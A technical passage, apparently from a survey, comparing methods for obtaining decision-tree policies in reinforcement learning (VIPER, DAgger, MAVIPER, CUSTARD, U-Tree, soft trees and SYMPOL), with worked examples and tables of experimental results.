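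VIPER's weights are cruder than this loss, and they don't help in this corridor. A third action, down, ends the run with no reward everywhere except at the turning. The worst action is therefore worth 0 in every cell where the choice matters, so all of these cells have a weight of 30. Resampling leaves their proportions unchanged, and a learner that could choose only between the two policies would still go left. AggreVaTe would go right, because it uses each action's own loss. The theorem that Bastani and colleagues prove about the corridor concerns the exact loss, not the weights. The weights match the loss when there are only two actions, since the worst action is then the only alternative. With more actions, a state can have a large weight because of a disastrous action that the tree would never take.

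### Tree sizes and scores

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The teacher was a network that plays from screen images and wins every point. The trees used seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, in nodes:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
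| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They attribute the difference to VIPER's accuracy in critical states. A tenfold reduction in size matters for formal verification, but a tree with 769 nodes is still far too large for a person to understand. Raising the score from 20 to 21 also made VIPER's tree six times as large.

On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher. The runner's actions are continuous forces, and a tree needs many leaves, each with a constant output, to approximate a smooth response.

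On cart-pole, VIPER reached the maximum reward of 200, while a baseline called fitted Q iteration reached 104.3 after 200,000 runs. As Bastani and colleagues describe it, this baseline refits a tree policy at every step, guided by a small neural network that learns the Q function at the same time, although its name suggests a tree fitted to Q values. The result therefore shows the benefit of starting from a trained teacher, but it isn't evidence about fitting a tree to Q values.

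VIPER's size advantage over DAgger may not be general. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues compared the two methods on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees of equal size scored about the same on average. Bastani and colleagues had used their own implementation of the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the different result: their teacher may not have provided accurate Q values, their trees were oblique, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. It is therefore unclear how much of VIPER's tenfold reduction in tree size comes from the weights.

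There is stronger evidence for running the copy and labelling the states it reaches, as DAgger does. For a 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 copies of trained networks, including trees, linear policies and small networks. DAgger clearly beat plain copying on simulated robots and on classic control tasks such as cart-pole. The copies almost always matched their teachers on the classic tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and on Atari games. Q-DAgger did best on Atari, where trees also tended to outperform the other kinds of copy.

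### When a small tree cannot follow the teacher

The guarantees for DAgger and Q-DAgger do not cover trees grown with CART. They require a learner with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Refitting to all the data achieves this if the loss is a strongly convex function of the policy's parameters, roughly a bowl with one lowest point. The linear kart controller's loss meets this condition, but a tree's does not, because moving one threshold can change the action in many states at once. CART may also miss the best tree even on fixed data. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic.

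In Kohler and colleagues' 2024 experiments on Atari Tennis, the usual procedure missed a better tree. No single tree of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues then extracted two 32-node trees, one for each side of the net, and added a rule that switches between them according to the player's position. The pair and its switching rule form one tree of almost the same size as the single 64-node tree, and it performed better.

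The lack of a guarantee matters less in practice, because VIPER's last step tests the trees from all the rounds and keeps the best one. A developer can find out whether that tree works in the simulator by measuring its return, without needing a theorem.

More seriously, the bound is not useful if no tree of the permitted size can imitate the teacher. In the bound, ε is the loss of the best available policy, and with T = 200 even a weighted loss of 0.5 per step allows a loss of 100 points. Ross and Bagnell illustrate the problem with two roads to the same destination. The teacher takes a short, narrow road between cliffs. No policy that the learner can represent steers well enough for that road, but some could safely take a longer one. Imitation still leads the learner to the narrow road, and weighting by Q doesn't help, because the teacher's Q values measure what the teacher would earn there,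 not what the tree would. The best policy of a readable form may thus behave quite differently from the best policy overall, which *SPOT* (2025) calls the imitation gap.

Recent results suggest that such gaps are common on harder tasks. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that VIPER matched its PPO teacher on cart-pole but scored 0.55 to the teacher's 0.97 on DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door. On a lunar landing task, VIPER scored 164 and the teacher 283. In Kohler and colleagues' 2024 study, oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games but failed to control two of the simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Axis-aligned trees scored far below the teachers on the Atari games.

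Sometimes a tree fails because of its features rather than its size. Garrido-Merchán copied a teacher for DoorKey on an 8 × 8 grid. Trees that tested the coordinates of cells did well on that grid but earned nothing on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. A list of nine logical rules about objects and directions, copied from the same 8 × 8 layout, earned 0.947 and 0.988 on those two grids. To copy a strategy such as "go to the key" so that it works on any grid, a tree needs features that describe where the key is relative to the agent.

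### Several agents at once

When several agents share a task, copying each agent's policy accurately may not be enough, because a mistake by one tree changes the situation for the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two extensions of VIPER. The simpler one, IVIPER, extracts a tree for each agent separately while networks control the other agents. This is suitable if only one agent will use a tree, but if several will, the training data don't include how the other trees behave.

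MAVIPER grows all the agents' trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before choosing a split for one agent, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each recorded state. It discards states where too few agents would act correctly, on the grounds that one correct action helps little if the rest of the team acts wrongly. It also changes the weights by averaging the loss from an agent's worst action over the actions the other agents might take.

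The difference is clearest in a game where two defenders must cover two targets while an opponent tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. Milani and colleagues limited the trees to depth 4 and tested them against a range of opponents. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77 percent of episodes, compared with 33 percent for IVIPER and 24 percent for trees that simply copied the networks. Each of MAVIPER's defenders relied mostly on features of a different target, whereas both of IVIPER's concentrated on the real one, which left the other uncovered and could reveal to the opponent which target was real. When only one agent used a tree, coordination mattered much less, and at depth 6 both methods kept more than three quarters of the networks' performance in almost every role.

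This study also includes a baseline that fits a regression tree to Q values and takes the action with the highest estimate. Defenders using this baseline succeeded in 0.4 percent of episodes. Milani and colleagues suspect that poor Q estimates caused this, since the method learns its values from scratch instead of taking them from the teacher. The placement of the tree's splits therefore doesn't fully explain the failure.

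### Agreement and performance on a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) gives an unusually clear test of how a copy's agreement with its teacher relates to its performance, because it reports both for two different copies of the same teacher. The task is to keep a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines running for three weeks by switching how its parts connect. The teacher is a PPO network that chooses among 219 actions. Its training was short, and by the end it still spread its probability over several actions.

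The training data included only states in which at least one line carried more than 85 percent of its limit. Each state was paired with three actions drawn at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with conflicting labels. The paper describes no further rounds in which the tree runs and the network labels new states, and no weighting by Q. The tree has 199 nodes and a depth of 18. On held-out stressed states, it chose the network's most probable action 78.3 percent of the time and one of its top three 99.9 percent of the time.

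A 22 percent rate of disagreement might suggest a worse controller, but the tree did better than its teacher. The second copy, a random forest that combines 100 trees, agreed with the network much less often than the single tree and controlled the grid equally well. Each controller ran for 100 new episodes:

| Controller | Agreement with the network's first choice | Mean reward | Full three weeks |
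|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |
| No action | – | 1,821 | 3 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several explanations for the tree's gain. The network sometimes picks a poor action at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The training data also concentrated on the states where decisions matter, and the on-off variables that describe the grid's connections suit a tree. Running the network so that it always took its most probable action would show how much of the gain comes from removing randomness. Garrido-Merchán computes that effect separately in his experiments and notes that removing randomness can help or hurt.

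The near-perfect agreement with the network's top three actions is less impressive than it looks, because a single leaf covers 89.6 percent of the samples and always switches the same substation. If that action is among the network's top three in nearly every stressed state, a rule that always chose it would score almost as well. The tree also relies mainly on which parts of the grid are connected, while the network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded. An engineer who reads the tree could therefore draw the wrong conclusions about the network.

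A higher reward did not make the tree safer at every moment. In one episode that it completed, it briefly pushed a line more than 20 percent over its limit. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, found a similar effect with a pole on a cart. Its depth-7 tree and the tree's teacher both kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but the tree rapidly reversed the force on the cart where the teacher pushed smoothly. Both earned the same return because the reward counted only the steps for which the pole stayed up. On a real machine, the constant reversals could wear out the motor.

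## Turning tree building into a reinforcement-learning problem

Imitation trains a teacher without regard to what a small tree can represent, then fits a tree to it. Topin and colleagues instead build the restriction into the training problem. Their agent starts each move with no information about the current state. Before acting, it gathers information through threshold tests, one at a time, and each test reduces its reward. It learns by trial and error both which tests to make and which actions to take, and the tests it settles on form a decision tree.

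The new problem is called an Iterative Bounding MDP. "Bounding" refers to the interval in which each feature's value is known to lie, which narrows with every test. The method has no teacher, so the term does not refer to a bound on the gap in return between a tree and its teacher. The training procedure is called CUSTARD ("Constrain Underlying Solution to a Tree; Apply RL to Domain").

This approach has three strong advantages. It evaluates a tree by the return the tree itself earns, so it can find behaviour that suits a small tree even if no unrestricted agent would behave that way. It also works with most reinforcement-learning algorithms, including those that use neural networks, whereas older methods that grew a tree during learning, such as U-Tree, relied on their own special data structures. Finally, the tree matches the trained network exactly, so there is no need to measure its fidelity.

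### Paying for each test

The construction starts from an ordinary MDP, called the base MDP, in which every feature has a known minimum and maximum. A state of the new problem is the base state plus an interval for each feature, with lower bound l and upper bound u, which adds 2n numbers for n features. Before the first test, each interval covers the feature's whole range.

The agent can take any action of the base MDP or an information-gathering action, which is a test. A test names a feature and a fraction v between 0 and 1, and compares the feature with the threshold

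$$t = l + v\,(u - l)$$

In the simpler version of the method, v can take p evenly spaced values, so there are p × n possible tests. With p = 1, every test cuts an interval in half. With p = 3, the agent can cut the interval at one quarter, one half or three quarters. Another version lets the agent choose any threshold and also allows continuous base actions.

The two kinds of action have different effects:

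| Action | Base state | Intervals | Reward | Discount on later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Stays the same | If the feature is at most t, u becomes t; otherwise l becomes t | ζ, usually a small penalty | γ_w |
| Base action | Changes as in the base MDP | All return to their full range | As in the base MDP | γ_b |

In the four-cell world, both coordinates range from 0 to 2. With p = 1, the first test of x has its threshold at 1, which is the one comparison an optimal tree needs. Kohler and colleagues trace an agent that starts in the upper left cell and uses this test. With a penalty of 0.01 per test, the run looks like this:

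| Step | Actual cell | Known range of x | Known range of y | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Test x ≤ 1 | −0.01 |
| 2 | Upper left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Right | 0 |
| 3 | Upper right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Test x ≤ 1 | −0.01 |
| 4 | Upper right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Down | 0 |
| 5 | Goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Test x ≤ 1 | −0.01 |
| 6 | Goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Down | 1 |

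After each move, the agent's knowledge of its position resets to the full intervals, just as a tree policy starts again from the root.

The penalty determines whether a larger tree is worth building. Suppose that γ_b is 0.99 and γ_w is 1, so that time spent on tests adds no discounting. Averaged over the four starting cells, the tree with one test earns 99.00 before penalties, and its tests reduce that by 100 times the penalty in total. A tree with no tests that always goes down earns 49.75. A second test would add penalties without improving the moves, so the one-test tree is the best solution for any positive penalty up to about 0.49. With no penalty, larger trees that make the same moves would be equally good.

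The second discount factor, γ_w, affects which tree is best. If it were also 0.99, the one-test tree would be worth only 48.8, even with no penalty for tests, because it needs twice as many steps to collect the same rewards. The tree that always goes down would then beat it. Kohler and colleagues use a single discount factor in their version of this grid, where the one-test tree is optimal only if each test earns a positive reward.

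Feature ranges also affect tree size, since thresholds are fractions of the current interval. In cart-pole, the velocities have no limits, so Topin and colleagues had to choose some. They limited the pole's angle to ±0.14 radians and set limits from ±1.4 to ±2 for the other features. When they tried ±10 for every feature, the trees were deeper. With p = 3, the first test of an angle between −10 and 10 can only use −5, 0 or 5, so the agent needs several more tests to reach a threshold such as 0.05.

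### Why the policy is a tree

A policy for an Iterative Bounding MDP is a decision tree only if it chooses actions from the intervals alone. An agent that could also see the base state would have no reason to accept the penalty for a test and would just take the best action. CUSTARD therefore hides the base state from the policy. *SPOT* describes any optimal policy of an Iterative Bounding MDP as a decision tree, which is true only under this condition.

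*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) gives three conditions a policy must meet to represent a decision tree. A node applies the same test to every state that reaches it, so the policy must depend only on the intervals. A tree starts again at the root for each move, so the policy must be memoryless. Each node holds a single test or action, so the policy must be deterministic. The intervals then stand in for a position in the tree, because they record the test results since the last move.

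A short recursive algorithm turns such a policy into a tree:

1. Give the policy the full intervals, which correspond to the root.
2. If it chooses a base action, create a leaf with that action.
3. If it chooses a test, create an inner node with that feature and threshold. Make two copies of the intervals, one with the upper bound lowered to the threshold and one with the lower bound raised to it.
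4. Apply steps 2 and 3 to each copy.

For the four-cell world, the algorithm queries the policy three times. Given the full intervals, the policy tests x ≤ 1, and this test becomes the root. The policy goes right when x is between 0 and 1 and down when x is between 1 and 2, and these two actions become the leaves. The algorithm needs no data or simulator, and a developer can run it at any point during training. The finished tree takes the same action as the network in every state because it records all of the network's choices.

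The algorithm stops only if every branch ends in a base action, so a policy that keeps testing along any branch gives an infinite tree. One remedy is to forbid further tests after a fixed number M, which also limits the tree's depth. Kohler and colleagues show that there are then at most (2pn)^M different sets of intervals after M tests, where n is the number of features. This bound is 576 for cart-pole with n = 4, p = 3 and M = 2, and about 10 trillion for a single feature with p = 10 and M = 10.

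With such a limit, the agent needs the number of tests it has already made, which cannot always be worked out from the intervals. With p = 3, an interval a quarter of its original width could come from one cut at one quarter or two cuts in half. Kohler and colleagues prove that the number of tests can always be worked out from the intervals if p + 1 is prime, as with p = 1 or p = 10.

The method does not require a model of the environment. A program can wrap an ordinary simulator, answer the tests by looking up the current features, and pass base actions through unchanged. Kohler and colleagues (2026) point out that two later studies wrongly describe the method as needing a complete model, and they think this is one reason comparisons often leave it out.

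### Correcting the learning targets

Standard Q-learning does not work if the policy observes only the intervals. Q-learning moves its estimate of Q for an action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. But every base action resets the intervals to their full range, so the next observation is always the root. Every base action therefore has the same estimated future value, and the agent learns to prefer whichever gives the largest immediate reward.

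In the upper right cell, for example, moving down leads to the goal and moving right leads into the wall. Both moves earn an immediate reward of 0 and return the agent to the root, so their targets are identical, even though moving down is worth 99 and moving right is worth nothing.

Topin and colleagues explain their solution in terms of two agents. The tree agent chooses the tests and decides when to stop, and the leaf agent then chooses the base action, given the final intervals. For the tree agent, each pass through the tree is a complete episode, and the final reward is the leaf agent's estimate of the value of stopping at that leaf. For the leaf agent, which doesn't observe the tests, each base action leads directly from one leaf to the next.

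Since the two agents choose among different actions, a single Q function can serve both. It uses a different target for each kind of action:

$$\text{base action: } \; r + \gamma_b \max_{a'} Q(\text{next leaf}, a') \qquad \text{test: } \; \zeta + \gamma_w \max_{a'} Q(\text{next intervals}, a')$$

The action a′ ranges over only the base actions in the first target, and over both base actions and tests in the second. The only change from ordinary Q-learning is that the target for a base action skips the root and uses the next leaf.

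To find the next leaf, the program must run the current policy through its tests, which roughly doubles the computation. Rewards also reach the top of the tree slowly, one level at a time. Topin and colleagues therefore add a second, "omniscient" Q function that takes both the base state and the intervals as input. The restricted Q function still selects every action, and the omniscient one supplies that action's value for the target. Both functions are trained on the same targets. Because the policy never uses the omniscient function to select an action, the result is still a tree, and the function is not needed after training.

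Topin and colleagues introduced the omniscient function to make training faster, but it has another benefit in the four-cell world. In the right-hand leaf, the corrected targets still give moving down and moving right the same value, as happened earlier when an agent had to learn values for merged states.

The omniscient function can break the tie because it treats the upper right cell and the goal separately, even though they are the two cells in the same leaf. Suppose the current policy moves right in this leaf, half of the leaf's data comes from each cell, and tests are free. Both actions are worth 100 in the goal, but in the upper right cell, moving right is worth 0 and moving down is worth 99. The restricted function averages over the two cells, which gives 50 for right and 99.5 for down, so the policy changes to down.

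PPO needs a similar change. It trains a policy network and a critic network that estimates values. In CUSTARD, the policy network receives only the intervals, while the critic receives the full state. Researchers had already used this arrangement, called "asymmetric" learning, to train robots from camera images. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) identified both versions of CUSTARD as examples of it.

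### The original experiments

Topin and colleagues tested CUSTARD on three tasks with three learning algorithms: PPO, a deep Q-network (DQN) and model-free episodic control (MFEC). DQN estimates Q with a neural network, while MFEC estimates it from the most similar situations in its memory. They compared the results with those of VIPER, which used either a DQN teacher or an exactly optimal teacher computed by backward induction. The table gives averages over 50 trials. On cart-pole, they limited every tree to depth 2.

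| Method | Cart-pole return | PrereqWorld return | PrereqWorld depth | PotholeWorld return | PotholeWorld depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, DQN teacher | 200.00 | −4.00 | 5.70 | 46.30 | 6.00 |
| VIPER, optimal teacher | 200.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 198.72 | −4.08 | 4.28 | 46.92 | 5.36 |
| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.32 | −4.04 | 4.16 | 45.39 | 1.04 |
| CUSTARD with MFEC | 200.00 | −4.00 | 3.92 | 49.18 | 9.74 |
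| Best possible return | 200 | −4 | | 50 | |

Cart-pole hardly separates the methods, since very small trees can balance the pole. The other two tasks show different advantages of direct training.

In PrereqWorld, the agent has to make a target item from other items, which may also need ingredients. Making an item uses up its ingredients, and every action except the last gives a reward of −1. In the version with seven items, the target requires items 1 and 2, item 1 requires item 5, and item 2 requires item 4. An agent that starts with nothing therefore needs five actions, so its best possible return is −4.

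All three versions of CUSTARD found shallower trees than VIPER. With MFEC, CUSTARD matched VIPER's average return with an average depth of 3.92, compared with 5.70 or 6.00 for VIPER. Topin and colleagues repeated the comparison between MFEC and VIPER with the optimal teacher, varying the number of items up to ten. With four or more items, CUSTARD's trees were smaller, and the difference grew with the number of items. Topin and colleagues explain that an unrestricted teacher can learn more complicated behaviour as the number of states grows, and that VIPER copies this behaviour. The optimal teacher also broke ties between equally good actions at random, so VIPER's trees had to represent some arbitrary choices.

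CUSTARD's trees were still larger than necessary, since a tree of depth 3 solves the seven-item version. This tree first checks whether the agent has item 1. If not, it checks for item 5, and the result determines whether the agent makes item 1 or item 5. If the agent has item 1, the tree checks for item 2 and, if that is missing, for item 4.

The penalty gives the agent little reason to find this depth-3 tree, which uses 12 tests in a complete run. A simple checklist of four questions, about items 5, 4, 2 and 1 in turn, uses 14. At 0.01 per test, the difference is only 0.02 points, which is easy to miss while the value estimates are still inaccurate.

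Topin and colleagues designed PotholeWorld to show what happens when a tree is too small to copy the best policy. The agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road, and each action moves it forward by a random distance between 0.5 and 1. Lane 1 has no potholes but gives 10 percent less reward per unit than lanes 2 and 3, where each pothole subtracts 5 points. The only feature is position, so the agent has to learn where the potholes are.

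The potholes are more than 1 unit apart, so at least one of lanes 2 and 3 is always clear for the next move. An optimal driver switches between those two and never uses lane 1. With the published pothole positions, the clear lane changes 17 times. A tree that avoids every pothole therefore needs at least 18 leaves and a depth of at least 5.

A tree with only one leaf must always drive in the same lane. Lane 1 scores about 45 points, lane 2 about −45 and lane 3 about −25. A tree trained to copy the optimal driver can't choose lane 1, because that action never appears among its training labels. Direct training can choose it, because it compares the scores of the three trees. With two tests, a tree can score slightly more, about 46, by using lane 3 along its longest clear stretch, between about 4.5 and 17.5 units, and lane 1 everywhere else. This is roughly the same score as VIPER's much deeper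 trees.

In the depth-limit experiment, Topin and colleagues capped the number of tests the agent could make per move and ran 50 trials at each limit. CUSTARD consistently earned more than VIPER. When the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, CUSTARD used lane 1, while VIPER still fitted its tree to the teacher's choices. The task is artificial, but it isolates a real weakness of imitation, which Ross and Bagnell illustrated with the narrow road between cliffs.

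Without a depth limit, CUSTARD with MFEC earned a return of 49.18, nearly 3 points more than VIPER. That gain is equivalent to a little over half a pothole per trip. However, CUSTARD's trees were slightly deeper than those copied from the optimal teacher.

PPO's shallow trees earned only about as much on the road as always driving in lane 1, but they were close to the best solution to the problem PPO was given. For PPO on this task, Topin and colleagues set ζ to 0 and both discount factors to 0.99, so each test reduced the value of all later rewards by 1 percent. With this discounting, always driving in lane 1 without any tests is worth about 33, while a policy that avoided every pothole would be worth only about 28, even if it needed just one test per move. The DQN version had the same settings and found deeper trees that earned more on the road, although those trees were worse solutions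 to the training problem.

The penalty, γ_w and the available thresholds together determine how large a tree is worth building, so users of the method have to choose them carefully. Topin and colleagues used different settings for different tasks and algorithms. They report that PPO had trouble learning PotholeWorld with ten thresholds per interval, and that it found the optimal policy less often with a penalty of 0.01 than with none.

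The DQN version of CUSTARD also trained for much longer than VIPER. It ran for a million episodes on each task, and a cart-pole episode can last 200 steps. VIPER's DQN teachers trained for 100,000 steps on cart-pole and PrereqWorld and a million steps on PotholeWorld, and VIPER then used at most 200,000 samples to extract a tree.

### An exact tree, but not always the best one

CUSTARD guarantees that the extracted tree behaves exactly like the trained policy, but not that the policy is good. The best policy that sees only the intervals corresponds to the tree with the best balance of return and tests, given the available thresholds, but the learning algorithm may not find that policy. Topin and colleagues neither proved that it would nor compared their trees with the best possible ones.

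In their two 2023 papers, Kohler and colleagues made this comparison on problems small enough that the best tree is known. They replaced the control task with classification. At each step the agent sees one of 16 points, each with two features, and has to name its class. Its answer does not affect which point comes next. A balanced tree of depth 2 classifies every point correctly, and they chose the rewards so that this tree was also the best solution to the Iterative Bounding MDP. Even so, neither the PPO nor the DQN version of CUSTARD found it consistently.

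To find the cause, they built a version of PPO for these small problems that stored the policy in a table and calculated every value exactly. It found the best tree every time. When they replaced the policy table with a neural network, training soon settled on worse solutions. When they kept the table but used a network to estimate the values, some runs found the best tree, but many did not. On these problems, then, the neural networks' errors were enough to cause failure, while restricting the policy to intervals was not. Yet the ability to use such networks is one of the method's main attractions.

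A common failure was a tree with no tests. Kohler and colleagues suggest that this happens because a test is worthwhile only if good actions follow it. Early in training, the agent has not yet learned how to use the results, so tests seem unhelpful and it makes them less often. It then has fewer chances to learn their value. The exact version eventually recovered, but with noisy value estimates the agent often didn't.

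For classification, they also gave an algorithm that provably comes as close as desired to the best return any such tree can achieve. The proof relies on the agent's answers not influencing which points it sees next. They left open whether any algorithm has a similar guarantee for control tasks, where each action affects the states that follow. The cart-pole results have proved hard to reproduce. In their 2026 replication, Kohler and colleagues obtained much lower average returns, and they attribute the difficulty mainly to how little the policy can observe.

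## Growing trees during learning and training them by gradient

Other direct methods train a tree on the original task, without the test actions of an Iterative Bounding MDP. Older ones start from a single leaf and add splits while the agent learns. More recent ones use the gradient methods that train neural networks, which improve a policy through many small adjustments. This is difficult with trees, because moving a threshold either changes no action or changes some of them abruptly. The gradient methods differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

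### Splitting leaves as the agent learns

U-Tree keeps a Q value for each action in every leaf, along with the experiences that ended in that leaf. To decide whether to split a leaf, it grows trial branches below it, sorts the experiences into them, and compares the groups' future rewards with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples plausibly come from the same distribution. If they don't, U-Tree keeps the trial branches. The branches can be more than one level deep, so U-Tree can find features that matter only in combination, as in the diagonal pattern where no first split helps CART.

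A node in U-Tree can also test an earlier observation or action, which gives the tree a short-term memory. McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, applied U-Tree to a simulated driver who weaves between trucks on a highway and can look in only one direction at a time. The task has over 21,000 states and 2,500 sensor readings, and a good driver sometimes has to remember the last three steps. Telling apart every sequence of three readings would take more than 15 billion internal states. U-Tree needed 143, and its policy drove better than one an expert had written in two hours.

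*Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning* (Uther and Veloso, 1998) extended U-Tree to continuous features, using techniques from regression trees. In 2001, Pyeatt and Howe published a tree method that also uses Q values to decide when to split. In the version that Roth and colleagues tested, each leaf records the recent changes to its Q values and splits when those changes appear to come from two distributions, a sign that the leaf mixes states of different value.

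All three methods split states by value, whereas Conservative Q-Improvement estimates how much a split would improve the policy. For a few candidate thresholds on each feature, every leaf keeps running estimates of the Q values that its two new leaves would have. The gain from a split is

$$v\,\big[\,p_1\,(\max_a Q_1(a) - Q_0) + p_2\,(\max_a Q_2(a) - Q_0)\,\big]$$

Here v is the share of all steps the agent spends in the leaf, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of those steps on each side of the threshold, Q₁ and Q₂ are the values in the new leaves, and Q₀ is the value of the leaf's current action.

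The earlier example with Q = 10x ± 0.5 shows the difference from CART. With a single leaf, going right has an average value of 5.4. CART splits at 0.5, which gives leaves whose best actions are worth 3.0 and 7.8. These values are 2.4 below and 2.4 above 5.4, so the gain is zero. A split at 0.9 gives leaves worth 5.0 and 10.0, and the gain is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.1, which is the benefit of correcting the action in the last tenth of the range. The slope cancels out because a split can't change how good the states are on average.

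The leaf splits only if the gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks slightly at every step without a split and returns to its starting value after each split. This reset delays the next split, giving new leaves time to learn their values. However, the published procedure takes Q₀ from the action the agent has just tried, so even a useless split can appear to have a gain if that action was a random exploratory one.

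Roth and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The results are averages over ten runs, after a search for good settings for each method:

| Method | Nodes | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.73 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 |

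Pyeatt's method scored from about −183 to −20, so its best run almost matched the new method's average. Much of the difference in reward therefore comes from reliability. The difference in size is harder to discount, because Pyeatt's trees scored around −103 when the settings held them to about 20 nodes. The seven-node trees did nearly as well as the 20-node ones in nine of the ten runs and failed in the other.

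Conservative Q-Improvement can only add nodes, so early splits stay at the top of the tree, where they affect the most states. These splits rely on Q values learned under a poor policy. A high starting threshold for splitting delays them, but if it is too high, training ends before the tree is large enough to work.

### Soft trees and what rounding does to them

Gradient methods can revise every part of a policy throughout training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO measure each action's advantage, which is how much its outcome exceeds the return the critic predicted for the state. They then change the policy's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Computing this change requires derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for the thresholds of an ordinary tree.

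Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by making the tree soft during training. Instead of sending a state down one branch, each node gives one branch the weight

$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot s-\phi)}}$$

and the other branch 1 − μ(s). The node has a weight β for every feature, a threshold φ and a steepness α. A leaf's influence is the product of the weights along its path, and the policy is the average of all the leaves' action probabilities, weighted by influence. All of these quantities change smoothly, so PPO can train the tree like a network.

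Silva and colleagues also examined whether Q-learning could train soft trees. They used a row of four states in which the agent should move right from the first two and left from the others, so the best threshold is 2.5. Even with suitable values already in the leaves, the Q-learning updates cancelled out at five thresholds, only one of which was correct. The policy-gradient updates cancelled out only at about 2.465. The example is tiny, but it gives a reason to prefer policy gradients for soft trees.

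A soft tree is hard to read because every node combines all the features and every leaf contributes to every decision. Silva and colleagues therefore round it after training. At each node, they keep only the feature with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. In each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

Dropping features can change a test completely. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, show a soft tree for cart-pole whose root depends on

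$$-1.14\,s_0 - 0.30\,s_1 + 0.94\,s_2 + 0.11\,s_3 + 0.99$$

where s₀ is the cart's position, s₁ its velocity, s₂ the pole's angle in radians and s₃ the pole's angular velocity. The largest weight is 0.94, so rounding leaves a test of whether the angle is above −0.99/0.94, or about −1.05. But an episode ends when the pole tilts by about 0.21. The rounded test therefore has the same result in every state, and half of the tree is never used.

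Rounding can change the policy even when each node already uses only one feature. Suppose a node gives weight 0.6 to a leaf that goes right with probability 0.55, and weight 0.4 to a leaf that goes right with probability 0.05. The soft tree goes right with probability 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so it usually goes left. The rounded tree follows the heavier branch and always goes right. A steeper α brings the soft tree closer to a hard one but shrinks the derivatives for states that aren't close to the threshold.

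The loss varied greatly between tasks in Silva and colleagues' experiments. The last column is for trees fitted to the recorded actions of the best model on each task:

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Rounded tree | Tree fitted to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
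| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Rounding barely lowered the score on cart-pole but lowered it by 186 points on lunar lander, although the rounded trees still beat the fitted ones on every task. These results are for the best agents from a search over many sizes. *CDT* (2020) rounds the same way by default, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) also picks the feature with the largest weight after training.

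### SYMPOL: a hard tree with approximate gradients

Marton and colleagues avoid the rounding step by keeping the tree hard throughout training. Their method, SYMPOL, writes the tree as an arithmetic function:

$$\pi(s) = \sum_{\ell} a_\ell \prod_{j} h_{\ell j}(s)$$

The sum runs over the leaves, a_ℓ holds the action probabilities of leaf ℓ, and the product runs over the nodes on the path to that leaf. Each h is 1 if the state takes the branch that leads to the leaf and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 for exactly one leaf, so the sum equals that leaf's probabilities. For the four-cell tree that tests x ≤ 1, the function is h × "right" + (1 − h) × "down".

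Every node stores a score and a threshold for each feature but uses only the feature with the highest score. It subtracts the threshold from that feature's value, passes the result through the S-shaped curve used in soft trees, and rounds the output to 0 or 1. The tree that acts in the environment is therefore always an ordinary axis-aligned tree.

SYMPOL ignores the rounding when computing derivatives, a trick called a straight-through gradient. If a feature is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the curve gives 0.45, which rounds to 0. The true derivative is zero, since a tiny change in the threshold wouldn't alter the result. SYMPOL instead uses the slope of the curve, about 0.25. If the other branch leads to better actions, repeated updates lower the threshold until it falls below 0.3 and the state switches branches. SYMPOL handles the choice of feature in the same way, so a node can change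 its feature during training.

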